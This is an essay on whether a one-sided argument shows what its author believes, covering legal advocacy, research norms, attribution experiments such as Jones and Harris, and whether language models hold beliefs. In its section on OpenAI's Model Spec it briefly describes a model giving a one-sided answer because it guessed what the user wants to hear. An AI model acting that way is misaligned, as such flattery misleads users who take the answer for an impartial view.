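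Pinto (2001), in *Commentary on Godden*, defines an argument as a set of statements that one person offers another to get them to accept a conclusion. He then argues that being persuaded by an argument requires an inference, and concludes that arguers invite their listeners to make one. He is correcting a misreading that made this invitation part of his definition. A critic could accept the definition and reject the conclusion by denying that persuasion requires inference. Pinto adds that presenting an argument doesn't itself involve making an inference, and that the arguer may have made one earlier or not at all.

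If he is right, whether the listener ought to make the inference is a separate question from whether the arguer ought to have offered it to this listener, which can be a matter of tactics or morals. The arguer's beliefs can matter to the second question without being relevant to the first. The opposing lawyer can check the weather report and look for a burst main without knowing what the driver's lawyer thinks.

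Whether an arguer believes a premise matters a great deal when the premise rests on her word. If the only evidence of rain is that a woman says she heard it on her roof, the listener has to trust her. An arguer also deceives people if she invites them to infer a conclusion from a premise she knows is false, unless they know what she is doing. So Pinto's account shows that an arguer need not have drawn the conclusion herself, but she must still be honest about the premises.

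### The advocate

Courts have long relied on lawyers who argue for conclusions they may not believe. In 1768 James Boswell, himself a lawyer, asked Samuel Johnson what he thought of supporting a cause that one knows to be bad. Johnson replied, according to Boswell's *Life of Johnson*, that a lawyer doesn't know whether a cause is good or bad until the judge decides it. He added that an argument that fails to convince the lawyer may convince the judge, and in that case the lawyer was wrong about it.

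Johnson's answer is a good one when the lawyer's doubts are about the strength of his arguments. It doesn't help a lawyer whose client has privately confessed. But Johnson had already told Boswell that a lawyer must state the facts fairly and must not lie to a judge, so Johnson was defending only the use of weak arguments.

Boswell then asked whether it was dishonest for a lawyer to pretend to be convinced. Johnson said it was not, because everybody knows that clients pay lawyers to sound passionate on their behalf. He compared a lawyer to a man who earns his living by tumbling on his hands but still walks home on his feet.

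The American Bar Association wrote part of this separation into its Model Rule 3.4(e), which bars a lawyer at trial from stating a personal opinion about the justness of a cause, the credibility of a witness or the guilt or innocence of an accused. The lawyer also may not claim personal knowledge of the disputed facts, except when testifying as a witness. One effect is that jurors can't infer a lawyer's beliefs from the lawyer's silence. If lawyers could tell juries that they believed their clients, those who did would often say so, and jurors would wonder about those who stayed silent.

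Model Rule 3.3 also forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of fact to a court. The driver's lawyer would have broken this rule if he had told a judge that it rained while knowing that the sky was clear. But a defence lawyer who knows that her client committed a crime can still argue that the prosecution hasn't proved it. The rules therefore let lawyers argue for conclusions they don't believe, but require them to be honest about facts they state themselves.

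Courtroom advocacy is compatible with the sincerity conditions. An advocate's speech is not a sincere assertion, and the bar would have little need for a rule against lawyers stating personal opinions if juries didn't care what lawyers believed. But advocacy does show that arguing doesn't always present the arguer as believing the argument. The presumption of belief can be cancelled, and in court the audience knows that it has been. How much such a role weakens an argument as evidence of belief is a separate question.

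### Publishing without belief

Researchers don't have clients and usually choose the positions they defend, so a reader might expect them to believe their own conclusions. In *Publishing without Belief* (2019), Alexandra Plakias argues that there is nothing wrong in itself with publishing a philosophical claim one doesn't believe, and she finds no convincing argument that the consequences are bad enough to condemn it. Readers can judge a paper by its reasoning, and the author's private doubts don't make that reasoning any better or worse.

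In *Philosophy without Belief* (2019), Zach Barnett argues that a philosopher can sincerely defend a view without believing it. Able philosophers disagree about nearly every interesting question. If that disagreement should lower a philosopher's confidence, it seems irrational for her to believe her own controversial views, but insincere to defend them without believing them. Barnett proposes that she instead hold the view she reaches when she sets the disagreement aside. He considers this sincere because the view reflects how the question looks to her on its merits.

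He compares her to a member of a team that answers logic problems by majority vote. A made-up example shows why such a team might want its members to vote for answers they think are probably wrong. Suppose that a team of five faces yes-or-no questions, that four members are each right 70% of the time and the fifth 80%, and that they work independently. If everybody defers to the strongest member, the team is right 80% of the time. If each votes for the answer she worked out alone, it is right about 86% of the time. Now suppose that a weaker member learns that the strongest has reached the opposite answer. If she considers only their two answers, her credence in her own should fall to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37, but she should still vote for it.

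Will Fleisher proposes that researchers have an attitude he calls endorsement towards theories they defend in this way. A researcher who endorses a theory is committed to working on it and arguing for it. This can be reasonable even when she doesn't believe it, because a field makes better progress if its members pursue different theories. In *Publishing without (Some) Belief* (2020), Fleisher limits Plakias's claim. A researcher may advocate a theory without believing it, but she should believe the statements in her paper that others will use as evidence, such as a report of what her instruments recorded.

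Işık Sarıhan objects to both of them in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*. Authors who doubt their own conclusions have usually noticed a gap in the argument or a counterexample they can't answer, and if they publish without mentioning it, they withhold something readers need to assess the claim. Sarıhan makes exceptions for an author who can't bring herself to believe the conclusion and can't say why, and for one whose doubts come from a general outlook unrelated to the claim. The second exception seems to cover Barnett's philosopher, if she is unsure only because philosophers disagree so much.

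This is a strong objection to hiding one's doubts, but it doesn't show that an author has to believe her conclusion. If she published the counterexample without giving her own opinion, she wouldn't be withholding any of the reasons that Sarıhan worries readers would miss.

Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright go furthest in their 2021 paper, *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors*. Philosophers have proposed norms of assertion, such as asserting only what is true, or only what one believes with good reason. Dang and Bright test the main claims of scientific papers against these norms, and use the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg to show that successful science has broken them. They also argue that science needs to break them, because collective inquiry depends on people putting forward results before anyone can tell which will last. A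 scientist who waited until she was convinced, all things considered, might never publish a result that conflicted with what her colleagues already thought.

In *Science, Assertion, and the Common Ground* (2022), Corey Dethier agrees that scientists can properly assert conclusions they don't know or believe, but thinks existing explanations are incomplete. Dethier argues that whether an assertion is proper depends on its common ground, which is what the speaker and audience both take for granted. Specialists who read a new result may take it for granted that the author is reporting where one line of evidence points. If a newspaper prints the same sentence for readers who don't share that assumption, they may reasonably take it as a statement of what the scientist believes.

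### Rules for language models

Developers of language models have had to write down how they want a model to respond when a user asks for one side of a case. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses it in training.

In the text as it stood in June 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. This excludes even white lies, such as saying that one loves an unwelcome present. The standard covers only sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which "both speakers know to not be a direct expression of one's first-person views". If a user asks for counterarguments or a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when the result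 differs from its considered views. Nor is it lying when it plays a role or tells a falsehood because the user asked it to.

Claude may add a caveat that an essay doesn't reflect its views, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic lists needless caveats among the habits that make Claude annoying. A missing caveat therefore doesn't show that Claude endorses the essay.

Like Johnson's defence of lawyers, this rule depends on what the audience knows. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, similarly compares performative assertions to the board game Diplomacy, whose players have agreed that they may tell one another falsehoods. A user who asks Claude to argue the driver's case knows that he asked for it, but if he forwards the essay to an insurer without saying where it came from, the insurer doesn't know. Anthropic leaves such cases to its rules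 on avoiding harm, because its honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions.

Context can also make clear that a speaker isn't stating a belief, even when nobody has asked for an argument. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without claiming that tarot works, and the person can still ask directly whether it does. But on contested political questions such as abortion, Anthropic wants Claude by default to keep its opinions to itself, though it can discuss the arguments. A lawyer at trial is under a similar restriction, but not just by default. All these rules presuppose that Claude has views to express or withhold, which is disputed.

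OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still wants its models to treat questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it expects the person to like it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats. If they ask about a US Supreme Court decision, ChatGPT should give them both sides' arguments unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan account.

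Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Anthropic distinguishes kinds of assertion, while these OpenAI provisions concern who chose the perspective. A model that followed them perfectly would give a one-sided answer to such a question only if someone had asked for one. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. A one-sided answer may therefore come from a model that has guessed what the user wants to hear. In that case nobody assigned the position, and the user may well take it for an impartial view.

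## How much does an argument tell an observer about the arguer's beliefs?

Someone who reads a one-sided argument may know that the author chose the side, know that a teacher or client chose it, or not know who chose it. Using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence, the reader can calculate how much this should affect their conclusion about what the author believes.

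### The likelihood ratio

The calculation is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For an observer who wonders whether an arguer believes her conclusion, the rule is:

posterior odds of belief = prior odds of belief × P(argument | believes) / P(argument | does not believe)

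The prior and posterior odds are the observer's odds that the arguer believes her conclusion, before and after the observer reads the argument. P(argument | believes) is the probability that she would produce this argument if she believed the conclusion. P(argument | does not believe) is the probability that she would produce it if she didn't, either because she thinks the conclusion is false or because she has no view. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If it is above 1, the argument is evidence that she believes the conclusion, and if it is below 1, the argument is evidence that she doesn't. If it is exactly 1, the observer has learned nothing about her belief.

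Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the law student thinks the streets are wet, and then reads her argument for the driver. Suppose also that 90% of students who think the streets are wet would choose the driver's side, compared with 10% of other students. If she picked her own side, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.86, which is a probability of about 0.79.

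If her teacher tossed a coin to assign the sides, and students always argue as they are told, she was equally likely to argue for the driver whatever she believed, so the ratio is 1. The probability stays at 0.3, even if her argument is ten pages long and has no gaps, as long as a student who didn't believe it would have been just as likely to write it.

Often the observer doesn't know how the student got her side. Suppose there is an even chance that she picked it and an even chance that the teacher tossed a coin. If she believes the streets are wet, the probability that she argues for the driver is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If she doesn't, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The ratio is about 2.3, and the posterior probability that she believes the streets are wet is 0.5. This is slightly below the midpoint between 0.79, the posterior if she picked her side, and 0.3, the posterior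 if a coin decided, because an argument for the driver also makes it somewhat more likely that a coin decided. Only 34% of students who picked their own side would have argued for the driver, compared with 50% of students who followed a coin.

An assigned argument can still be evidence of belief if believers tend to write differently from nonbelievers. Suppose the teacher assigned the side, and students write a strong argument 60% of the time when they believe the conclusion and 50% of the time when they don't. A strong argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability that the student believes the conclusion from 0.3 to about 0.34. A weak argument has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.26.

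So an observer can learn about the student's beliefs from how the student came to argue her side, and from any quality that is more common in believers' arguments than in other people's. Validity probably isn't such a quality, since people can argue validly from premises they merely suppose.

An assigned side can still be evidence of what the arguer believes if he had some choice in the assignment. A lawyer has to argue his client's side, but he decided to take the client. If he would accept the driver's case 80% of the time when he believed the driver and 60% of the time when he didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and an observer who started at a 0.3 probability that he believed the driver should move to about 0.36. Similarly, if a teacher assigns sides by coin toss and then lets students swap, those who dislike their side will look for someone to swap with, and more of the students arguing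 for the driver will believe him after the swaps.

Quality is hard to interpret because it also depends on skill. Ten strong arguments with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.73 if every one were independent evidence, but they aren't independent if the student writes well on any subject. Asking her to argue the other side too, and seeing whether she does it worse, would be more informative. Researchers can make the same comparison with a language model.

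An observer can use the same rule to estimate how likely it is that the arguer holds her conclusion for the reason she gives. Suppose the observer knows she thinks the streets are wet, and considers it equally likely that she thinks so because of the rain or because she soaked her shoes. People whose belief rests on the rain might mention the rain 90% of the time, while those whose belief rests on their shoes might mention it 60% of the time because it makes a more respectable argument. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.5, so her mentioning the rain raises the probability that her belief rests on it from 0.5 to 0.6.

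### What readers infer from assigned essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, set out to test a theory which implied that people treat arguments roughly as this rule recommends. The theory predicted that a speaker's freedom to choose a side would affect observers' judgments more when the opinion he expressed was unexpected. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. With a ratio of 9, a freely chosen argument raises a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.5, but raises a prior probability of 0.95 only to about 0.99. An argument for a side assigned by coin toss changes neither probability.

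In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a political science exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. Depending on the reader, the exam question shown with it told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, told him to criticise it, or let him choose. The answer was about 200 words long and always followed the instructions. The researchers gave it a few familiar arguments and some crossings-out, and thought it worth a C+.

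The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude by guessing how much he would agree with ten statements, such as that Cuba had a right to choose its own form of government. The total could range from 10, for extreme opposition to Castro, to 70, for extreme support. The readers' own attitudes averaged about 32.

When the writer had chosen his side, readers rated his support for Castro at 59.6 on average if he had defended Castro and 17.4 if he had criticised him. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap shrank from about 42 points to about 21, so readers did take the instructions into account. But they still treated the assigned essays as evidence of the writer's beliefs, since otherwise there should have been no gap.

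Readers disagreed most about the writer whose question required him to defend Castro. Their estimates of his attitude had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other three groups. Apparently some took the essay almost at face value and others ignored it. They may also have relied on their own opinions, since readers who were more favourable to Castro tended to think this writer was too. But the group had only ten readers, and the correlation could have been due to chance.

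Jones and Harris ran a second experiment in case some readers had missed the instructions or thought the question odd for an exam. This time they presented the essay as a draft of an opening speech for a college debate, where people expect speakers to defend positions they don't hold. Readers' estimates of what the writers with no choice believed were again far apart, at 41.3 and 23.7. The readers knew about the constraint, because they rated the freedom of the debater assigned to defend Castro at only about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having some readers first write a speech on an assigned side made no systematic difference to their estimates.

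The second experiment also included speeches that gave both sides. Readers rated a debater who gave a balanced speech at about 40 if the team's adviser had told him to attack Castro, and at 33 if the adviser had told him to defend Castro with the same speech as the result. This difference is sensible, because failing to argue as instructed is a sign of reluctance. But readers thought the debater who gave a balanced speech when told to attack Castro was no more favourable to Castro than one who had defended Castro as instructed.

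In a third experiment, 121 students heard tape recordings of speeches about racial segregation. The speaker had been given a list of stock arguments to draw on, so he didn't need convictions to find material. Listeners estimated the speaker's own views on a scale from 15 to 105, where high scores meant opposition to segregation. They rated a speaker from New Jersey at 59.7 if the experimenter had told him to defend segregation, 89.5 if the experimenter had told him to attack it, and 90.1 if he had chosen to attack it. They presumably expected a northern student to oppose segregation, so his free choice added little, as the theory had predicted. The prediction failed for a speaker from Georgia, perhaps because listeners knew that southern students' views on segregation varied.

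### Replications and a flaw in the method

In *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, Nalipay (2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 students in the Philippines. The essays were about the Reproductive Health Law, which had passed four months earlier. The table compares the average estimates with those of Jones and Harris. All three scales ran from 10 to 70, but the Philippine one used different statements.

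| Experiment | Chose to argue for | Chose to argue against | Told to argue for | Told to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, exam answer on Castro | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Jones and Harris, debate speech on Castro | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |
| Nalipay, essay on the Reproductive Health Law | 54.0 | 33.3 | 52.8 | 31.5 |

Whether the writer had a choice made no detectable difference in the Philippine experiment. The gap between the two essays was about 21 points either way. For assigned essays, that gap is the same size as in the first Castro experiment, but readers inferred much less from the chosen essays. This may be because the wording of the assignment left them unsure that the writer had picked his side. Jones and Harris's free-choice question explicitly offered the writer both sides, whereas Nalipay's asked only for a short essay "regarding" the law, written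 like the opening statement in a debate.

Other critics have objected to the questions researchers ask readers. Someone who thinks an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer cannot say so on an agree–disagree scale, because the middle of the scale means that the writer is neutral, not that the reader doesn't know what the writer thinks. Kim and Park (2018), in the Korean-language paper *기본적 귀인오류와 대응편향의 검증에서 태도귀인 패러다임의 방법론적 오류로 인한 문제점*, also describe David Funder's 1987 concern that people who are given an essay and asked what its author thinks may reasonably assume the essay is supposed to help them answer.

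Kim and Park tested the objection on American students, using essays about whether talking face to face is better than email or the telephone. Before asking readers to estimate the writer's attitude, they asked whether the readers could judge it correctly. Of the 50 readers whose writer had been told which side to take, 22 said no, compared with 3 of the 48 whose writer had a choice. Among those who said no, the side the essay took made no significant difference to their estimates. But this comparison combined both conditions and included only 25 people, 8 of whom had read the essay in favour, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

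Across all readers of assigned essays, the usual result remained, and they still tended to infer the writer's view from the side he argued. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the writer's attitude at 4.85 if the essay favoured talking face to face and 4.00 if it opposed it. In a second experiment, Kim and Park asked readers how confident they were in their estimates, also from 1 to 7. Average confidence was 6.16 when the writer had a choice and 5.46 when he didn't, so readers of assigned essays were less sure but still fairly confident.

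The missing "don't know" option can't explain the whole effect. Readers who learned nothing from the essay but had to give a number could have guessed the attitude of a typical student, and that guess should have been about the same whichever essay they read. Funder's suggestion does explain why their guesses followed the essay, and it implies that people would infer less from assigned arguments they came across outside a laboratory. An observer can also consistently say that he can't judge a writer's attitude correctly and still lean slightly towards the side the writer argued, and with a ratio of 1.2 he should do both.

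### Whether the inference is an error

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) is named for the tendency to infer people's lasting dispositions from behaviour that their situation can entirely explain. Gilbert and Malone compare the mistake to concluding that a balloon contains helium because it rises on a windy day. On their account, an observer should first work out how people usually behave in the situation, and infer something about a particular person only if that person's behaviour goes further. A hostage who makes anti-American remarks under threat has done what most people would do, but if his remarks are stronger than the threat seems to require, he may have some sympathy with his captors.

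They distinguish four ways observers can go wrong. An observer may not notice the pressure, may underestimate its effect, may see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or may allow for the pressure but not enough. Jones and Harris's readers had noticed the pressure, so one of the other three would have to explain their estimates.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, deny that the readers were making a mistake in reasoning. If a light bulb fails to come on during a power cut, that is no evidence that the bulb is broken, because a working bulb would stay dark too. Similarly, an essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison is poor evidence that its writer supports Castro. But a teacher's instructions don't guarantee that a student will comply. If some opponents of Castro would refuse to defend him, a student who does defend him is a little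 more likely to be a supporter. Gilbert and Malone themselves note that a debate coach's instructions only change a debater's incentives and leave him technically free to write what he likes.

A simple calculation shows how much an observer's inference depends on compliance. Suppose everyone follows an instruction to argue for what they believe, but only some people follow an instruction to argue against it. The table shows the probability an observer should assign to the writer holding a view after reading an essay for or against it, starting from a prior of 0.3.

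| How the writer got the side | Probability after an essay for the view | Probability after an essay against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with a ratio of 9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Assigned; 25% would argue against their own view | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Assigned; 67% would | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Assigned; 85% would | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Assigned; everyone would | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Unless everyone complies, readers should attribute somewhat different beliefs to each assigned essay's writer. So the difference Jones and Harris found doesn't by itself show that their readers were irrational.

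The psychologists Morris and Larrick made this argument in 1995. Walker and colleagues report that Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers how likely people with different views would be to write the essay, with and without instructions. Readers assumed that about 85% of people would comply with the instructions, and their judgements of the writer were consistent with their assumptions.

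Walker and colleagues extend the argument to attitudes and pressures that vary in strength. They represent the writer's attitude by a number *d* and the pressure on him by a number *s*, both positive if they favour the essay and negative if they oppose it. The probability that he writes it is 1/(1 + e^−(*s* + *d*)). For a neutral writer under no pressure (*d* = *s* = 0), the probability is 0.5. Instructions with a strength of 2 raise it to about 0.88. An ideal observer in this model infers a good deal from a chosen essay and less from an assigned one, which is the pattern that Jones and Harris found. The observer stops inferring anything noticeable only when the pressure is strong enough to make more than 98% of people comply.

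The model also accounts for evidence that people don't simply neglect situations. In 1982, George Quattrone told readers what an essay's author already thought and asked how much pressure the experimenters had put on him. Even when the author agreed with his own essay, readers inferred some pressure to write it. His attitude could explain the essay, but they still attributed it partly to the situation, much as other readers had inferred attitudes from essays that instructions could explain. Both inferences can be reasonable if neither an attitude nor an instruction is always enough to make someone write the essay.

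This is a good defence of inferring something from an assigned essay, but readers can still infer too much. In both Castro experiments, the gap between assigned essays was about half as large as the gap between chosen ones. The table above would give the same ratio only if about 40% of people were willing to argue against their own view. If 85% were willing, the gap between assigned essays should be about a tenth as large as the gap between chosen ones. The comparison is rough, because an attitude score isn't a probability, but it suggests that readers inferred too much unless they expected many writers to refuse.

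Walker and colleagues make a similar assumption without drawing attention to it. They suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 2.5 around neutral. A writer one standard deviation against Castro would then follow instructions to defend him only about 38% of the time. This seems too low for an exam, where a student who attacked Castro when the question asked for a defence would probably lose marks. Walker and colleagues don't claim their figures are exact, and they say the amount of discounting depends on those figures.

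People seem to expect more refusals than there are. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked college students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter asked them to, and according to Gilbert and Malone, nearly three quarters predicted that they would not. But Walker and colleagues report that about 67% of the students he actually instructed to write an essay on a controversial policy complied. In the table, an observer who expects 25% compliance should reach 0.63 after an essay for the view, while one who expects 67% should reach only 0.39. Readers who share the students' expectations could therefore reason correctly and still be badly wrong about the writer.

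Walker and colleagues would call this a misjudgement of a particular kind of situation, not a fundamental error in social reasoning. They also admit that explaining all of readers' inferences by a systematic underestimate of pressure would not really defend readers, since it would only redescribe the bias in terms of probability. The distinction is important for a theory of how people reason, but it does little to help a student whose friends think she believes the case her teacher assigned her.

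Readers could also have inferred something from how well the writer argued. Walker and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Jones and other colleagues in which readers saw strong and weak essays for and against legalising marijuana. When the writer had been told which side to take, readers thought someone who wrote a weak essay against legalisation was more favourable to it than someone who wrote a weak essay for it, apparently because they expected a willing writer to do better. Walker and colleagues compare this to a lukewarm letter of recommendation. Teachers often feel obliged to write a letter when a student asks, so the letter's strength is more informative than the fact that they wrote it.

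Jones and Harris also considered this explanation. A writer who is assigned a side can still choose his arguments, and they thought a fluent defence of Castro might suggest some sympathy for him. They expected the effect to vanish if the person merely read out someone else's speech. But the quality of the answer probably didn't justify much of what their first readers inferred. A C+ answer with a few familiar arguments is about what one would expect from a reluctant student who had attended the previous week's lectures and been instructed to use them.

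None of these essay experiments could show whether readers judged the writers' attitudes correctly. Jones and Harris invented their writers, and Kim and Park composed the essays themselves, so there were no true attitudes to compare with the readers' estimates. To measure how much an assigned argument reveals about its writer's beliefs, researchers would need to ask people for their views privately, assign them sides at random, record who refused, and check whether those who agreed with their side wrote anything that the others didn't.

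## What would count as a language model's belief?

To run that experiment on language models, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a model's own view. They can't ask a model privately, because everything it writes is a continuation of some context. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model has views at all, and about whether to look for them in its behaviour or in its internal workings.

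### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On one view, a system has beliefs if treating it as having them helps an observer predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called treating a system this way the intentional stance. An observer can predict that a woman will put on boots because she thinks the streets are wet, without knowing anything about her brain. The view allows that machines could have beliefs too.

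*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition of belief that Eric Schwitzgebel wrote for language models. On this definition, a model believes a claim if it consistently produces that claim, or text that fits with it, when asked about it directly. Researchers can easily test this, but the paper warns that answers to questions are limited evidence of belief, since a model that answers consistently may be inconsistent elsewhere.

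Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply a more demanding test. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as the model's degree of belief in a claim, and check whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For example, if a model's answers suggest a credence of 0.9 in rain, it should also recommend boots and predict puddles. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that more capable models are generally more predictable in this way.

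For someone who accepts Dennett's view, this comes close to showing that those models have beliefs. A critic might answer that an observer could predict everything the driver's lawyer says in court by assuming that he believes the driver, and that the assumption would fail only outside court, when he talks to his wife. So a pattern of behavior counts as belief only if it holds outside the role, and it is hard to say when a language model is outside a role.

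### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. The usual ways of getting honest credences from people depend on payment. An experimenter might ask a woman for her credence *x* in rain, then pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. She can expect the most money by reporting her real credence. If that is 0.8, she can expect 84 cents by reporting it and only 80 cents by claiming to be certain. A model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little besides producing text. Companies have since deployed many models as agents, which gives observers more behaviour to study, but nobody has solved the problem of payment.

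Researchers can, however, see inside a model much better than they can see inside a person. A model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list through a series of stages, called layers. Researchers can read these numbers, which they call activations, change some of them and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for something in the activations that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They would call it belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

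- Accuracy: it marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats a sentence and its denial as opposites, gives the same result for two wordings of one claim, and works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job candidates.
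- Use: the model relies on it to work out what to write.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Suppose researchers alter the activations that mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper. That would be evidence that it had been using the representation.

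Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can check it only on settled questions, where true statements also have other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence isn't enough either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. People often ask for arguments about unsettled matters, such as whether humans have free will, where nobody can check a representation for accuracy. An observer would have to rely on uniformity, hoping that a representation found with sentences about capital cities also works for free will. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found cases in which a model seemed to separate true from false differently for positive and negative statements about cities.

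Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets their standards. They accept that, on many accounts, a creature can have beliefs without such a representation, and they require one partly because it would be useful to researchers. So their position conflicts less with Dennett's than it first appears to. If a model's behaviour fitted a belief perfectly but nobody could find a matching representation, Dennett's followers would attribute the belief to the model, while Herrmann and Levinstein would say that attributing it wasn't very helpful.

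### The denial that models believe or infer

Others deny that language models can have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's 2022 argument that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans came to track the truth about some things. Similarly, a model might predict the next word of an accident report better if it represented whether rain had fallen. This answers the objection well, but it shows only that models *could* represent truth.

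Boghossian excludes machines from inference on the grounds that nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning, though people might hold the designers, builders or users responsible. He ties responsibility to control, which is why people aren't directly responsible for how well they digest food. He excludes non-human animals for the same reason.

Even if Boghossian is right, models could still have beliefs, because a creature might have beliefs without making inferences in his sense. The piping plover, a small shorebird he discusses, is a likely example. It pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, because the bird's representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that representations also interact this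 way in mere association, though he allows that Kornblith's account may describe what people call inference in animals and machines. Most people would say the plover believes that the animal is harmless, but they wouldn't want to hold the bird responsible.

The argument doesn't settle the question of inference either. Whether people hold machines responsible is a fact about people, and it could change without anything changing inside the machines. Control is a better criterion, but it's hard to apply. A model's answer could have been different because the program selects words according to probabilities, but that variation comes from chance rather than control.

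The ability to check a conclusion and withdraw it is a more promising kind of control. Mark Richard gives the example of a man whose light won't go on and who comes to believe, without being aware of any reasoning, that he pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. Richard thinks it makes sense to hold the man responsible for the belief because he can keep it or reject it. Boghossian replies that this control covers only the result of the reasoning, and that the man would have to reason explicitly to decide whether to keep the belief. A language model can also write out a review of its answer and then retract the answer. Boghossian could deny that writing a review amounts to carrying one out, but he would have to base that on how the model works, not on the fact that nobody blames models.

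Boghossian says he is singling out the notion of inference that matters for judging how rational a thinker is. An observer who only wants to know whether a model's later answers will be consistent with its argument doesn't need that notion.

### Whose belief it would be

Suppose a user asks a model to play a driver's lawyer, and it writes, "I am certain the streets were wet." The certainty, if there is any, could belong to the fictional lawyer, the helpful assistant the developer trained the model to be, or the underlying network, which can produce both characters.

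*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises three contributions to this question. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argued that the behaviour of conversational models is best understood as role play, and that people shouldn't attribute human-like mental states to them. Marks and colleagues (2026) developed this into the persona selection model, in which a language model constantly infers which persona best fits the context, because its early training inclined it to take the part of whoever wrote the text. Chalmers (2025) asks what kind of thing people are talking to when they talk to a language model. His discussion bears on the difference between a model that only plays a role and one that has realised it, so that the character is more than a performance.

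If everything a model writes is role play, a user can't end the role play by typing, "Stop acting and tell me what you think," because the reply would come from the assistant, which is another role. The "considered views" that Anthropic's constitution attributes to Claude would then belong to that character. But if a model can realise a role, the assistant seems a better candidate for having beliefs than a lawyer it plays, because the company trained the model to be the assistant over many conversations, whereas the lawyer may exist for only a page.

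The answer affects what a test of belief measures. A neutral question normally gets the assistant's answer, while a measurement of activations describes the network as it processes a particular text. Sturgeon and colleagues use both methods. They use "beliefs" to mean a model's results on their tests, and do not claim that it literally believes anything.

### Asking neutral questions

The simplest test is to ask a model for its view before telling it which side to argue. A working definition of its prior belief is the stance it gives consistently. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues put 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions to four models, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model was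 inconsistent, which left 145.

The rewording was an important check, because five repetitions aren't enough to distinguish a firm stance from a moderate preference. A model that took one side 80% of the time would give that answer five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Discarding the inconsistent cases also means that Carro and colleagues' findings apply to questions that all four models answered fairly consistently.

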